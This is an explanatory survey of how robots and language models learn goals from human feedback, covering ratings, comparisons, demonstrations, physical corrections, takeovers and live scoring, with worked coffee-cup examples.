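In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) study which reward functions a given data source can't distinguish, even with infinite data. One source is at least as good as another if it can distinguish every pair of reward functions that the other can. This gives a partial order, so some sources rank above others, but some pairs of sources can't be ranked.

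Exact scores beat error-free comparisons. Anyone who knows the total reward of every trajectory can work out how the trajectories rank, but nobody can recover the scores from the ranking. (The result needs exact scores. A person's marks out of ten are rounded, so two trajectories with the same mark may not be equally good.)

Neither total scores nor Q-values are always more informative. A Q-value is the reward that the robot can expect from now on if it takes a particular action. Suppose one reward function always gives 5 points for an action, and another gives 0 or 10 with equal chance. The action has a Q-value of 5 under both, so only the total scores of individual attempts can distinguish them. Now suppose two reward functions always give the same total, but one gives it early and the other late. A Q-value taken halfway through can distinguish these, because it counts only the reward still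 to come, but total scores can't. A robot with both kinds of data can rule out more reward functions than it could with either alone.

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If the owner's β is 1, she picks a route that is one point better 73 percent of the time and a route that is five points better 99 percent of the time. A robot that asked her the same question thousands of times could work out the size of the gap from how often she picks the worse route. If she never made mistakes, the robot could learn only which route is better. This works only if labellers' mistakes follow the formula exactly and they answer every question many times, so it isn't a reason to prefer careless labellers.

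When outcomes depend on chance, the robot needs to know how strongly the owner prefers one outcome to another, as well as how she ranks them. Suppose a fast route either delivers hot coffee or soaks the laptop, depending on luck, and a slow route always delivers lukewarm coffee. The owner ranks hot coffee first, lukewarm coffee second and a soaked laptop last. The robot still can't tell which route to take, because that depends on how much worse the soaked laptop is. If she demonstrates the slow route, the robot can tell that it should take that one. Comparisons of individual outcomes can therefore miss information that a demonstration reveals. Larian and colleagues' larger tests used environments without chance, so the ranking of feedback types they found with unlimited feedback may not hold in other environments.

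Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the robot stays in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show that, in a fixed environment, most of the sources they study contain enough information to work out the best policy, even when it isn't enough to identify the reward function. The robot doesn't need to distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. The ambiguity can matter if the robot moves to an environment where its actions have different effects. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, then for a wide range of sources the learned reward function could be almost anything in the parts of the new environment that work differently.

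All of this assumes that the robot has the right model of how people act on their goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study learning from demonstrations when that model is wrong. By misspecification they mean this error in the model of behaviour, not a goal missing from the hypothesis space. Most methods assume, for instance, that people discount future rewards at a steady rate, but behavioural research suggests that they don't. Skalse and Abate derive conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the robot draws faulty conclusions. They consider a fully accurate model unrealistic, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred goal.

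### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Small grid worlds keep the mathematics manageable, but they differ greatly from the problems robots face. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* reports a larger test in ten simulated environments. Six involve moving a body, such as a two-legged walker or a swimmer, three involve driving, and in one a robot arm sweeps an object into place. The researchers generated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. For most types, they used 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps. They trained a neural network on each type of feedback to predict reward, then trained a policy to earn high predicted reward.

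Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally gave the best results, with exceptions such as the swimmer, where demonstrations did best. Some types of feedback matched the expert policies in three of the environments. In others, such as the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", every type did much worse than training on the true reward.

When the researchers added noise, rewards learned from descriptions stayed closer to the true reward than those learned from ratings and comparisons. Moderate noise sometimes led to better policies, particularly with corrections. The researchers suggest that the noise kept the reward model from giving too much weight to pairs of segments that were almost equally good.

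The simulated descriptions were unlike anything a person would say, so this result doesn't show that people should describe what they want in words. The researchers sorted all the recorded moments into 10,000 clusters of similar states and actions, then gave the reward model the average true reward of each cluster. For a coffee-cup task, a description would be "moments with the cup at this height and the elbow moving at this speed are worth 0.7". A rating, by contrast, gave a single number from one to ten for up to 50 steps, so the reward model had to infer which steps deserved the credit. The advantage of descriptions probably comes largely from their finer detail.

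The test was uneven across channels in other ways too. Ratings, comparisons and descriptions came directly from the true reward, while demonstrations and corrections came from trained policies that weren't always optimal. The experiment matched the number of messages but not the time they would take. Someone who spent ten seconds on each comparison would need about 28 hours for 10,000 of them, and 10,000 demonstrations would take far longer. The noise was simple random variation, which leaves out wrong clicks and misunderstood instructions.

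Combining all six types of feedback had mixed results. Averaging the six reward models worked as well as the best single type for one running robot, but no better than a typical single type for a two-legged walker. In earlier trials, pairs of feedback types often did better than either type alone, as long as the pair didn't include corrections.

A learned reward that closely tracked the true one didn't reliably produce a good policy, which fits well with the mathematics of ambiguity. A simulated ant's learned rewards were close to the true reward but its policies were poor, while a simulated humanoid reached nearly expert performance with learned rewards that were much further off. How accurately a robot learns the goal is therefore a separate measurement from how well it acts on it.

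### When the robot has had enough

A robot that keeps asking questions wastes its owner's time, and one that stops too early may act on a bad guess. Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, compared ways for a robot to decide when it has had enough feedback. One rule uses entropy, the robot's uncertainty about the reward function. It rescales the fall in entropy to run from 0 to 1:

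confidence = (H_max − H) / (H_max − H_min)

H is the current entropy, and H_max and H_min are the highest and lowest values it can take. The robot stops when its confidence passes a threshold.

The other rule uses regret. The robot doesn't know the true goal, so it draws many reward functions from its current beliefs. For each one, it works out how much worse its present policy would do than the best possible policy. The researchers scale this loss so that 0 means as good as the best policy and 1 means no better than acting at random. The robot stops when:

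P(loss ≤ ε | feedback so far) ≥ α

Here ε is the largest loss the designer will accept, and α is the required certainty, such as 95 percent.

In simulated grid worlds, the bound on the robot's loss fell almost to zero after four demonstrations. Corrections reduced the loss faster than comparisons did, and with comparisons it levelled off above zero within 40 answers. With emergency stops, the bound rose and fell without settling. However, comparisons did better than corrections when measured by entropy. This is probably because the corrections steered the robot towards its destination, which quickly taught it to behave well even though many reward functions still fitted the feedback.

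The researchers scored each rule by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both stopping too early and failing to stop when the feedback is sufficient. The regret rule scored higher than the entropy rule for every type of feedback. A simpler rule, which stops once the policy has stayed the same for several updates, did slightly better than the regret rule with emergency stops (0.07 against 0.05), but both scores are too low for either rule to be useful there.

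Regret is a more sensible measure than entropy if the robot only needs to do its job. A robot may be unsure whether its owner cares two or three times as much about keeping it away from the laptop as about keeping it low. If every desk it works at has a low route around the laptop, it will choose the same route either way. Measuring entropy would lead it to keep asking questions, even though the answers wouldn't change its behaviour. However, the robot can only measure regret in environments it knows about, so it may still behave badly at a different desk.

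### Every feature is known in advance

In all of these studies, the robot can represent the correct reward from the start. Both papers by Larian and colleagues use a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Ghosal and colleagues build in the fact that tile colours determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues allow any reward function over the robot's states and actions. This set is much larger, but it still excludes rewards that depend on anything the state description doesn't record. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, the true reward is a function of the same states and actions that the reward model sees.

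The stopping rules also depend on this assumption. Both measure uncertainty only among the reward functions the robot can represent, so a robot with no feature for the laptop could satisfy either rule and still carry the coffee over it.

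## Demonstrations given before the task

Before the robot arm carries any coffee, its owner can demonstrate the task by moving the arm through one whole carry, keeping the cup upright and curving around the laptop. The robot can learn from this demonstration in two ways. In behaviour cloning, it learns to copy the owner's actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, it looks for a reward function that would explain those actions, then plans its own route to score well on it.

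### Copying the actions

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes how a recording becomes training data. A computer logs the robot's joint positions and camera images. For each moment, the model receives these and predicts the next movement, and training nudges its prediction towards the movement the person made. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which describes a robot model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, puts this as a formula. Training looks for the policy π that maximises the average, over all the recordings, of:

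log π(a | o, l)

Here o is what the robot observes, l is the instruction in words, and a is the next few movements in the recording. The formula contains no reward function.

A robot that copies its owner's demonstration reproduces details that nobody would think to list as features, such as the way she slows down before setting the cup of coffee on the desk. It also reproduces the tremor in her hand and any pointless detour, but the copy doesn't include her reason for curving around the laptop. If she moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, the robot may repeat the old curve and carry the coffee over the keyboard. Small copying errors can also build up as the robot carries the cup.

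Developers try to solve this with more demonstrations, and more varied ones. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, and Xiaomi (2026) published figures for its own.

| Model | Demonstration data |
|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | About 10,000 hours on robots |
| LingBot-VLA (2026) | About 20,000 hours of teleoperation on nine kinds of two-armed robot |
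| GR00T N1.7, from NVIDIA | 20,000 hours of first-person video of people, as well as robot data |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (2026) | 100,000 hours recorded without a robot, and over 7,200 hours on robots in real homes, among other data |

Someone who teleoperated a robot for 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to record 20,000 hours. Potter adds that the controls are clumsy, that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings seem to be useful for training.

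Even models with near-perfect benchmark scores can fail when a scene changes slightly. Kadam and Parsa describe two tests based on LIBERO, a popular set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the first, two models, OpenVLA and π0, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the standard tasks but failed every time after the testers moved the objects slightly. A later model, π0.5, still succeeded 38 percent of the time on one group of tasks. In the second, a new camera angle or starting position cut success from about 95 percent to under 30 percent, and many models largely ignored the instruction. The models had apparently memorised the training scenes.

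These models date from 2024 and 2025, and simulated scenes are a narrow test. π0.5 also cleaned homes it had never seen, and its developers found that data from other robots and environments was important for this. That fits Larian and colleagues' finding that people should spread their feedback over different environments.

### Inferring the reward

A robot that has inferred why the owner curved around the laptop can plan a new route when the laptop moves. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this idea to the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy.

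Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, set out a common version of the method. The robot starts with a guess at the weights and works out how someone with those weights would probably act. It then compares the features of that behaviour with those of the demonstration and adjusts each weight in proportion to the difference:

change in weight ∝ feature in the demonstration − feature expected under the current weights

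It repeats this until the two nearly match. In the coffee-cup example, the owner demonstrates route B, which has a height of 2 and a closeness to the laptop of 0. If the robot starts with both weights at zero, it predicts that she will choose among A, B and C at random, which gives an average height of 2.33 and an average closeness of 1.67. Her demonstration is lower on both, so both weights become negative, as they should.

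This method discards the tremor, but also everything else the features leave out, including the gentle landing. A single carry can also fit several goals. Suppose the robot is inferring whether the owner wants to avoid the laptop, keep the cup upright, or move in curves. She has four routes, since she can curve or go straight with the cup upright or tilted. Each route scores 1 if it meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and β, which measures how reliably she chooses, is 1. On the first desk, the laptop blocks the straight path, so she curves around it with the cup upright. On the second, the laptop is on the curved path, so she goes straight.

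| Possible goal | At the start | After the first carry | After the second carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 33% | 33% | 42% |
| Keep the cup upright | 33% | 33% | 42% |
| Move in curves | 33% | 33% | 16% |

The robot learns nothing from the first carry about which goal is right, because all three goals make that carry equally likely. The second carry is evidence against the goal that favors curves. However many careful carries it sees, though, the robot can't distinguish the first two goals, because a careful owner always avoids the laptop and keeps the cup upright. It could distinguish them by asking her to compare two bad carries, one that takes an upright cup over the laptop and one that takes a tilted cup around it.

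People may also neglect some features while they concentrate on others. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks for extra demonstrations and tells the person which neglected features to attend to. It then uses a separate β for each feature, high for the ones it asked about and low for the rest. If an owner is thinking about the laptop and holds the cup at a careless height, the robot infers little from that height because its β for height is low.

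### Goals or mistakes

Suppose the cup passes over a corner of the laptop during the demonstration. The owner may not mind, or her hand may have slipped. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her goals into actions, including mistaken ones. The robot observes only the resulting policy, p(R), and many pairs of p and R produce the same policy.

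| What the owner wants | How she turns it into actions |
|---|---|
| To protect the laptop | She plans well, with occasional slips |
| Nothing at all | She makes these movements whatever she wants |
| To make exactly these movements | She always picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly these movements | She always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To soak the laptop | She plans as in the first row, but for the opposite of what she wants |

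Watching her at more desks doesn't help, because every pair predicts the same actions everywhere. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The three middle rows need little more than a program for the owner's behaviour, so they are close to the simplest possible explanations. The last row is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the middle three because it has to specify when people go wrong and by how much, though this is a conjecture. The results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

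People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) shows that these assumptions don't always lead to a single explanation. People who saw only a few actions gave a range of explanations, and a model that allowed for false beliefs and biases as well as preferences could reproduce that range.

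We can reasonably dismiss the idea that the owner wants to soak her laptop and fails every time, but the proof shows that our reason for dismissing it must come from outside the demonstrations. The harder practical question is how accurate the robot's assumptions must be. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 proof that, when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward. That is a worst case, but the proof's condition holds for a robot arm, whose movements vary continuously.

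### Where the missing assumptions can come from

One option is to learn a person's mistakes from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn the planner and had mixed results. A learned planner could lead to better inferences than a wrong assumption about the person's bias. But the method had to replace an exact planner with an approximate one, which worsened the inferences far more than learning improved them.

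Schwarzer and colleagues skip the planner and train a model to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using behaviour collected on tasks whose rewards they already know. These known rewards supply the information that demonstrations lack. If an owner tends to point at the place where she wants the cup, the model can learn what pointing means without treating it as a failed attempt to carry something. The method scored close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour, and it worked on simulated reaching and pick-and-place tasks. It requires people to behave the same way in training and in use.

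Another option is to set a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. The robot keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. In the coffee-cup example, route A scores 5 points less than B if the owner minds about the laptop. Suppose her housemate carries the cup along A. If his limit is 2 points, the robot will conclude that the laptop doesn't matter. If his limit is 6 points, it will keep both possibilities open.

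Kim and colleagues prove that flawed demonstrators can be enough to recover rewards under which the best behaviour is nearly optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to optimal, as long as their demonstrations cover enough situations. However, the limits have to be true, because the robot will discard the correct goal if the housemate is careless and his limit is too strict. A reward function that gives every action the same score also satisfies any set of limits, so the method needs extra rules to exclude it.

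Robot developers have found a simpler fix: labeling the mistakes. According to Kadam and Parsa, π0.7, a model from April 2026, receives each recording together with information about it. This lets poor demonstrations improve the model instead of making it worse. The labels are a form of evaluation, so the model receives oversight through a second channel as well as through demonstrations.

Using a different channel can also avoid an error that affects demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues point out that someone with a wrong idea of how a robot moves will give poor demonstrations, because demonstrating involves planning a route. She may still be able to tell which of two recordings of the robot carrying something is better. Learning from her comparisons requires assuming that they are sound, but this may be more plausible than assuming that her demonstrations are.

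### Written examples for language models

Language models learn from demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on text. A person writes a good answer to a prompt, and the model learns to predict each token of it. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained first on about 13,000 prompts with written answers, then using people's rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts.

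Most prompts have many good answers, but a demonstration usually shows only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) compares two assumptions that could help a model learn from such examples. One is that the reward function belongs to a small known set, and the other is that the demonstrator's way of answering belongs to such a set. If the demonstrator is always right, the assumption about rewards is weaker and therefore safer, because people can choose among equally good answers in many different ways.

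One person won't write 13,000 answers to personalise a writing assistant, so Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, tested a method that uses fewer than ten. The method, DITTO, briefly fine-tunes the model on the person's examples, then has it write its own answers to the same prompts. It treats the person's text as better than anything the model writes, and the output of later versions of the model as better than that of earlier ones. This turns a handful of examples into a large set of comparisons without further work from the person.

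Sixteen people each wrote or edited four emails, then judged emails on new subjects without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the four emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the person wrote and revised | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no personal information | 27.3% |

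Many participants were doctoral students used to prompting language models, yet their instructions did slightly worse than their examples. Some of what they wanted was apparently easier to show than to describe.

Shaikh and colleagues also tested demonstrations against comparisons. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of answers. The 500 comparisons worked less well than DITTO with four demonstrations, even when the model that wrote the answers had already trained on the demonstrations. When it hadn't, its answers were so unlike the researcher's writing that choosing between them revealed little. A demonstration can show the model something it wouldn't have produced by itself. But this test involved only one person, and the models personalised with DITTO sometimes refused to write computer programs.

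GPT-4 and the small model behind DITTO are now far out of date, and newer work needs even fewer examples. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, propose that a language model may already be able to suit individual users. Their system turns a few samples from a user into a compact code that sets a small group of adjustable weights. It did particularly well with a single sample. If they are right, the sample mostly selects from behaviour the model could already produce.

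A writing sample may also reveal more about style than about goals. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) measures how much each token contributes to personalisation. In writing tasks, tokens that carry style mattered most, while in conversation, tokens that carry information about the user mattered more. So an assistant can learn how someone writes to her landlord from her old emails to him, but may still not know what she wants from him.

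### Clues already in the room

A robot can learn something about its owner before she teaches it anything. Shah and colleagues give the example of a room with an intact vase in the middle of the floor. If the owner had been walking through this room without caring about vases, the vase would probably be broken by now. The robot doesn't need to have watched her. It adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the present state s under each reward function r:

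P(s | r) = Σ P(past | r), over all pasts that end in s

The robot then favours the reward functions that make the room's present state most likely. Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated rooms with incomplete instructions. The robot walked around the vase when it was told only to reach a door. It also avoided stepping on a moving toy train, while a robot penalised for any change broke the train to keep it in one place. In another room, the robot had no instructions, but it saw apples in a basket and began to pick more.

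The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the owner would have taken. An intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. When the robot didn't know where she had started, it avoided the vase, because it considered pasts in which she might have walked into it. The robot also needs a rough idea of how long she has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it can attribute the vase's survival to luck. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much she wants things done. For example, it would infer from two apples picked in 100 steps that she doesn't want apples very much.

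Jeon and colleagues treat the state of a room as another choice the person has made, from all the states the room could have been in. In their example, a robot sees a spotless carpet beside a paved path and infers that people have avoided the carpet. This inference works only if walking on the carpet would have left marks. Ring stains everywhere on the coffee owner's desk except around the laptop would be similar evidence, and providing it would take none of her time.

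Shah and colleagues gave their robot a complete model of how its world worked and a hand-written list of features, including the number of broken vases. Without that feature, the robot could not have learned from the intact vase that its owner wanted the vase protected.

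## Corrections while the system is acting

When the owner pushes the robot's arm, there is still time to save the laptop. But she touches the arm for perhaps a second, at one point on its path, and the robot has to work out from that what she wants for the rest of the movement.

### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues treat the push as a hint about a path the owner would have liked better. Their robot starts with a planned path, ξ_R, which is the best one under its current weights. When she pushes, the robot bends that path in the direction of the force to estimate the path she intended, ξ_H:

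ξ_H = ξ_R + μ · A⁻¹ · U

U is the force she applies at this moment, and zero at every other moment. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the force over the neighbouring points, so that the path bends smoothly, and μ sets how far it bends. The robot then totals each feature along both paths and changes the weights in proportion to the difference:

new weights = old weights + α · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Φ is the list of feature totals, and α sets how much the robot learns from one push. The robot plans the best path under the new weights and follows it. It repeats this cycle at every time step while she is touching the arm.

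Suppose the robot gives height a weight of −1 and closeness to the laptop a weight of 0. It is following route A, which passes over the laptop and has a height of 2 and a closeness of 5. The owner pushes the arm sideways, and the bent path has a height of 2 and a closeness of 2. With α = 0.5, the weight on closeness becomes 0.5 × (2 − 5) = −1.5. Route A now scores −9.5, while route B, around the laptop, still scores −2. The robot switches to B, which takes the cup completely clear of the laptop, although the owner's push moved it only part of the way.

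The update rule comes from the same choice model as before, with an added penalty for the effort of pushing the arm far from its plan. This penalty doesn't depend on the owner's goal, so it drops out of the update. To keep up with her corrections, the robot stores only its best guess at the weights. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared this shortcut with a slower method that tracks the robot's uncertainty. In a small simulation, normalised regret was 0.62 for the shortcut and 0.55 for the slower method.

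A robot could also adopt the bent path without learning anything about the goal. When Losey and colleagues simulated this on the laptop task, each push fixed only a short stretch of the route. The robot that learned from the pushes needed four before it avoided the laptop by itself. Learned weights also apply to parts of the task that the person hasn't corrected, so an arm pushed away from one obstacle will keep further from the next one too. The method doesn't cover preferences about timing, such as a wish for the arm to slow down near people.

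Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people with technical backgrounds, using a real seven-jointed arm and the three cup tasks described earlier. Participants tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with a conventional one. With the learning robot, they used less force and spent less time touching the arm, and the arm's movements were closer to the desired ones (p < 0.0001 for each).

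On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the conventional one 1.7. They didn't find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode". In each task the robot had only one weight to learn, and the researchers had chosen the goal and shown participants the ideal path. The study is good evidence that replanning saves effort, but it couldn't show whether the robot could identify which feature a push was meant to correct.

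The person correcting a robot also needs to know what it has learned. Losey and colleagues had their robot keep pulling gently towards its current plan while someone pushed it. A completely limp arm would be easier to move, but the person pushing it couldn't feel where it was heading, so they wouldn't know whether to push again.

### Pushes that change too much

Moving a seven-jointed arm in exactly one way is hard. Someone who pulls the cup sideways may also lift or tilt it, and the update rule treats all these changes as deliberate. Suppose the owner's push lowers closeness from 5 to 2, as before, but also raises height from 2 to 4.5.

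| | Weight on height | Weight on closeness | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | −1 | 0 | A or B |
| After a clean push | −1 | −1.5 | B |
| After a clumsy push, updating both weights | +0.25 | −1.5 | C |
| After a clumsy push, updating one weight | −1 | −1.5 | B |

If the robot updates both weights, it learns to avoid the laptop but also wrongly infers that the owner likes the cup held high. It takes route C, the higher way around, and she has to push again to correct it.

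In 2018, the same research group proposed a simple remedy, shown in the last row. The robot assumes that each push is about one feature, so it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which can differ from moment to moment. The rule depends on scaling the features so that their changes are comparable, and it can still choose the wrong one. If the owner had lifted the cup more than she moved it sideways, the robot would have learned only from the lift, which was a mistake. Neither rule helps when a push is about something the robot has no feature for.

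Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards her body. She had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. When the simulated person pushed without error, the two update rules worked equally well.

Results from twelve real people were more mixed. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, updating one weight at a time left the robot with a better estimate of the goal. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the angle weight, which was already right, but the robot learned the height less accurately. In both tasks the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo things. But they didn't spend significantly less time or force on corrections, and the robot carried the cup about equally well under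 either rule. Participants also knew which rule the robot was using, so some may have adapted their pushes to it.

### Learning without a list of features

Both rules need a designer to list the features. Mehta and Losey (2024), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, replace the weighted sum with a neural network that scores each state of the robot and its surroundings. They train it on three channels at once by turning everything into comparisons:

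- A demonstration should score higher than slightly distorted copies of itself.
- A correction should score higher than the stretch of path it replaced, and higher than distorted copies of the correction.
- If the person ranks one trajectory above another, it should score higher.

The robot makes the distorted copies itself, so each demonstration or correction produces many comparisons without further work from the person. It trains three networks on the same feedback and averages their scores. Before it asks for a ranking, it looks for two trajectories on which the networks confidently disagree. It then calculates the best path directly, because reinforcement learning would require long trial and error beside a person.

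In simulation, six pieces of feedback split evenly among the three channels led to lower regret than six pieces from any one channel or pair. The next two best options were corrections alone and corrections with demonstrations. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing. The robot retrained after each correction, so the next one could address whatever was still wrong, but it received all the demonstrations before it had learned anything.

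Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each participant taught the robot from scratch with four methods, giving each method six pieces of feedback. The combined method had significantly lower regret than two of the three alternatives on the table and pouring tasks, and it beat all three on the keeping-away task. Participants rated it the best learner and preferred it to the same two alternatives. Speed may explain some of that preference, because those two took over 15 minutes to teach and train, while the combined method took about 10.

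The four methods differed in how they learned as well as in the feedback they used, so this study can't show how much the corrections contributed. It does suggest that corrections are useful once most of the behaviour is already right. Two of the alternative methods let people choose between correcting part of the robot's movement and demonstrating the whole task again. After two demonstrations the robot was still so far off that everyone chose to keep demonstrating.

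Mehta and Losey compared their method, which doesn't use a feature list, with two that build rewards from features. They tested all three with simulated people who gave 20 pieces of feedback. When the designers had supplied every relevant feature, the network did about as well as the other methods on the table task. It had higher regret than one of them on the laptop task, and higher regret than both when it had to keep a cup upright. When one feature was missing, it did better than both on the laptop and cup tasks and better than one on the table task. With no features supplied, it did better than both on all three tasks. It still can't learn about anything that the state leaves out, such as the position of a laptop.

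### What the moment of a takeover reveals

A robot can learn from when a person steps in, as well as from where she moves it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment. It would do better to learn to avoid that situation, and for this it only needs to know that the driver stepped in. People can often spot a mistake that they couldn't correct well themselves.

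Luo and colleagues turn this into a reward of −1 for the action just before a takeover and 0 for every other action. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that minimizes takeovers. Because it also counts future rewards, it learns to avoid earlier actions that lead to a takeover.

The first test used simulated experts who were bad at the task but good at noticing mistakes. A score of 100 means performance equal to that of a strong reference policy.

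| Task | Expert's own score | Learning from well-timed takeovers | Learning from randomly timed takeovers | Best method that copied the takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| One-legged hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The copying methods were variants of DAgger, an algorithm that adds an expert's corrections to the training data. They struggled because the experts' actions were poor, while the robot that learned from the timing of corrections far outperformed the experts. Randomly timed corrections removed most of the benefit in the first two tasks. In the hopping task the robot still reached 75 with random timing, so something other than timing must explain part of its success there. Results also worsened as the experts became less accurate at noticing mistakes.

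A robot arm supervised by a real person learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth 95 percent of the time.

If a takeover is evidence that something was wrong, the absence of one should be evidence that things were going well, though how strong depends on whether anyone was watching. Luo and colleagues' simulated expert steps in 95 percent of the time when the robot's action is clearly worse than the expert's, and 5 percent of the time otherwise. The table shows how the strength of the evidence changes if such a person watches only part of the time and never steps in while looking away.

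| Share of time watching | Takeover: evidence of a bad action | Silence: evidence of an acceptable action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 50% | 19 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 20% | 19 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

A takeover by a distracted person is as informative as one by an attentive person, because it proves that she was looking. When she doesn't intervene, the robot learns almost nothing about whether it acted well. But *RLIF* gives the absence of a takeover a reward of 0, the highest available, whether or not anyone is watching. If the coffee owner leaves the room during training, the robot gets that same reward for carrying the coffee straight over the laptop.

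### Robots trained on takeovers

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* uses takeovers in almost the opposite way. It learns from what the person does after taking control, while a separate model, called a value function, evaluates the actions that came before. The value function predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and it is trained on attempts labelled as successes or failures. If an action lowers the predicted number of steps by enough, the system marks it "positive", and otherwise "negative". The policy trains on both kinds of action with their marks, and when deployed it is instructed to produce positive ones.

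Physical Intelligence always marks the actions a person takes during a takeover as positive, whatever the value function predicts. The company considers this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, the assumption Luo and colleagues set out to avoid. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which describes a humanoid robot for shops, uses the same rule and treats takeovers as examples of how to recover from a mistake.

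On the hardest tasks, which were folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These gains come from both takeovers and the robot's own practice, so they don't isolate the effect of the takeovers.

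Physical Intelligence says takeovers are mainly useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot things it wouldn't have tried. Taking control disrupts the task, and even experts do it with uneven quality. Takeovers also can't do much about subtler faults such as slowness. If a robot folds every shirt correctly but takes twice as long as it should, the operator has no clear moment to step in.

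### Live scoring and reaction time

A person can also give feedback while the system is acting, without touching the controls, by pressing one button for "good" and another for "bad". The best-known method of this kind is TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009. The system learns to predict which signal the person would give for each action, then chooses the action with the best prediction. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it doesn't add up predicted future signals, because it assumes that the person has already considered the consequences.

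The difficulty is working out which action a signal refers to. By the time the owner has noticed the cup over the laptop and pressed "bad", the arm has moved on. TAMER handles this by spreading the credit or blame over recent actions, according to how long people usually take to react:

share of an action = probability that the person's delay puts the cause within that action

Suppose the arm makes a new movement every 0.2 seconds, and the owner's reaction delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. When she presses "bad", the movement that has just ended gets no blame, since she couldn't have reacted to it yet. Each of the three movements before it gets a third of the blame.

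Two of those three may have been harmless. Over many carries, the robot can work out which movement was the problem if its path varies. The movement over the laptop will be blamed every time, while the others will be blamed only when they come just before or after it. If the arm follows the same path on every carry, the robot can't tell them apart, however often she presses the button.

Faster control makes it harder to tell which action a signal refers to. The arms in *π∗0.6* receive 50 commands a second, so the same spread of 0.6 seconds would cover 30 commands. When each action lasts several seconds, the problem almost disappears. People may also press "bad" early, because they can see where the cup is going. A model that allows only for delays will then attribute the signal to movements that came before it, rather than the one the person had in mind.

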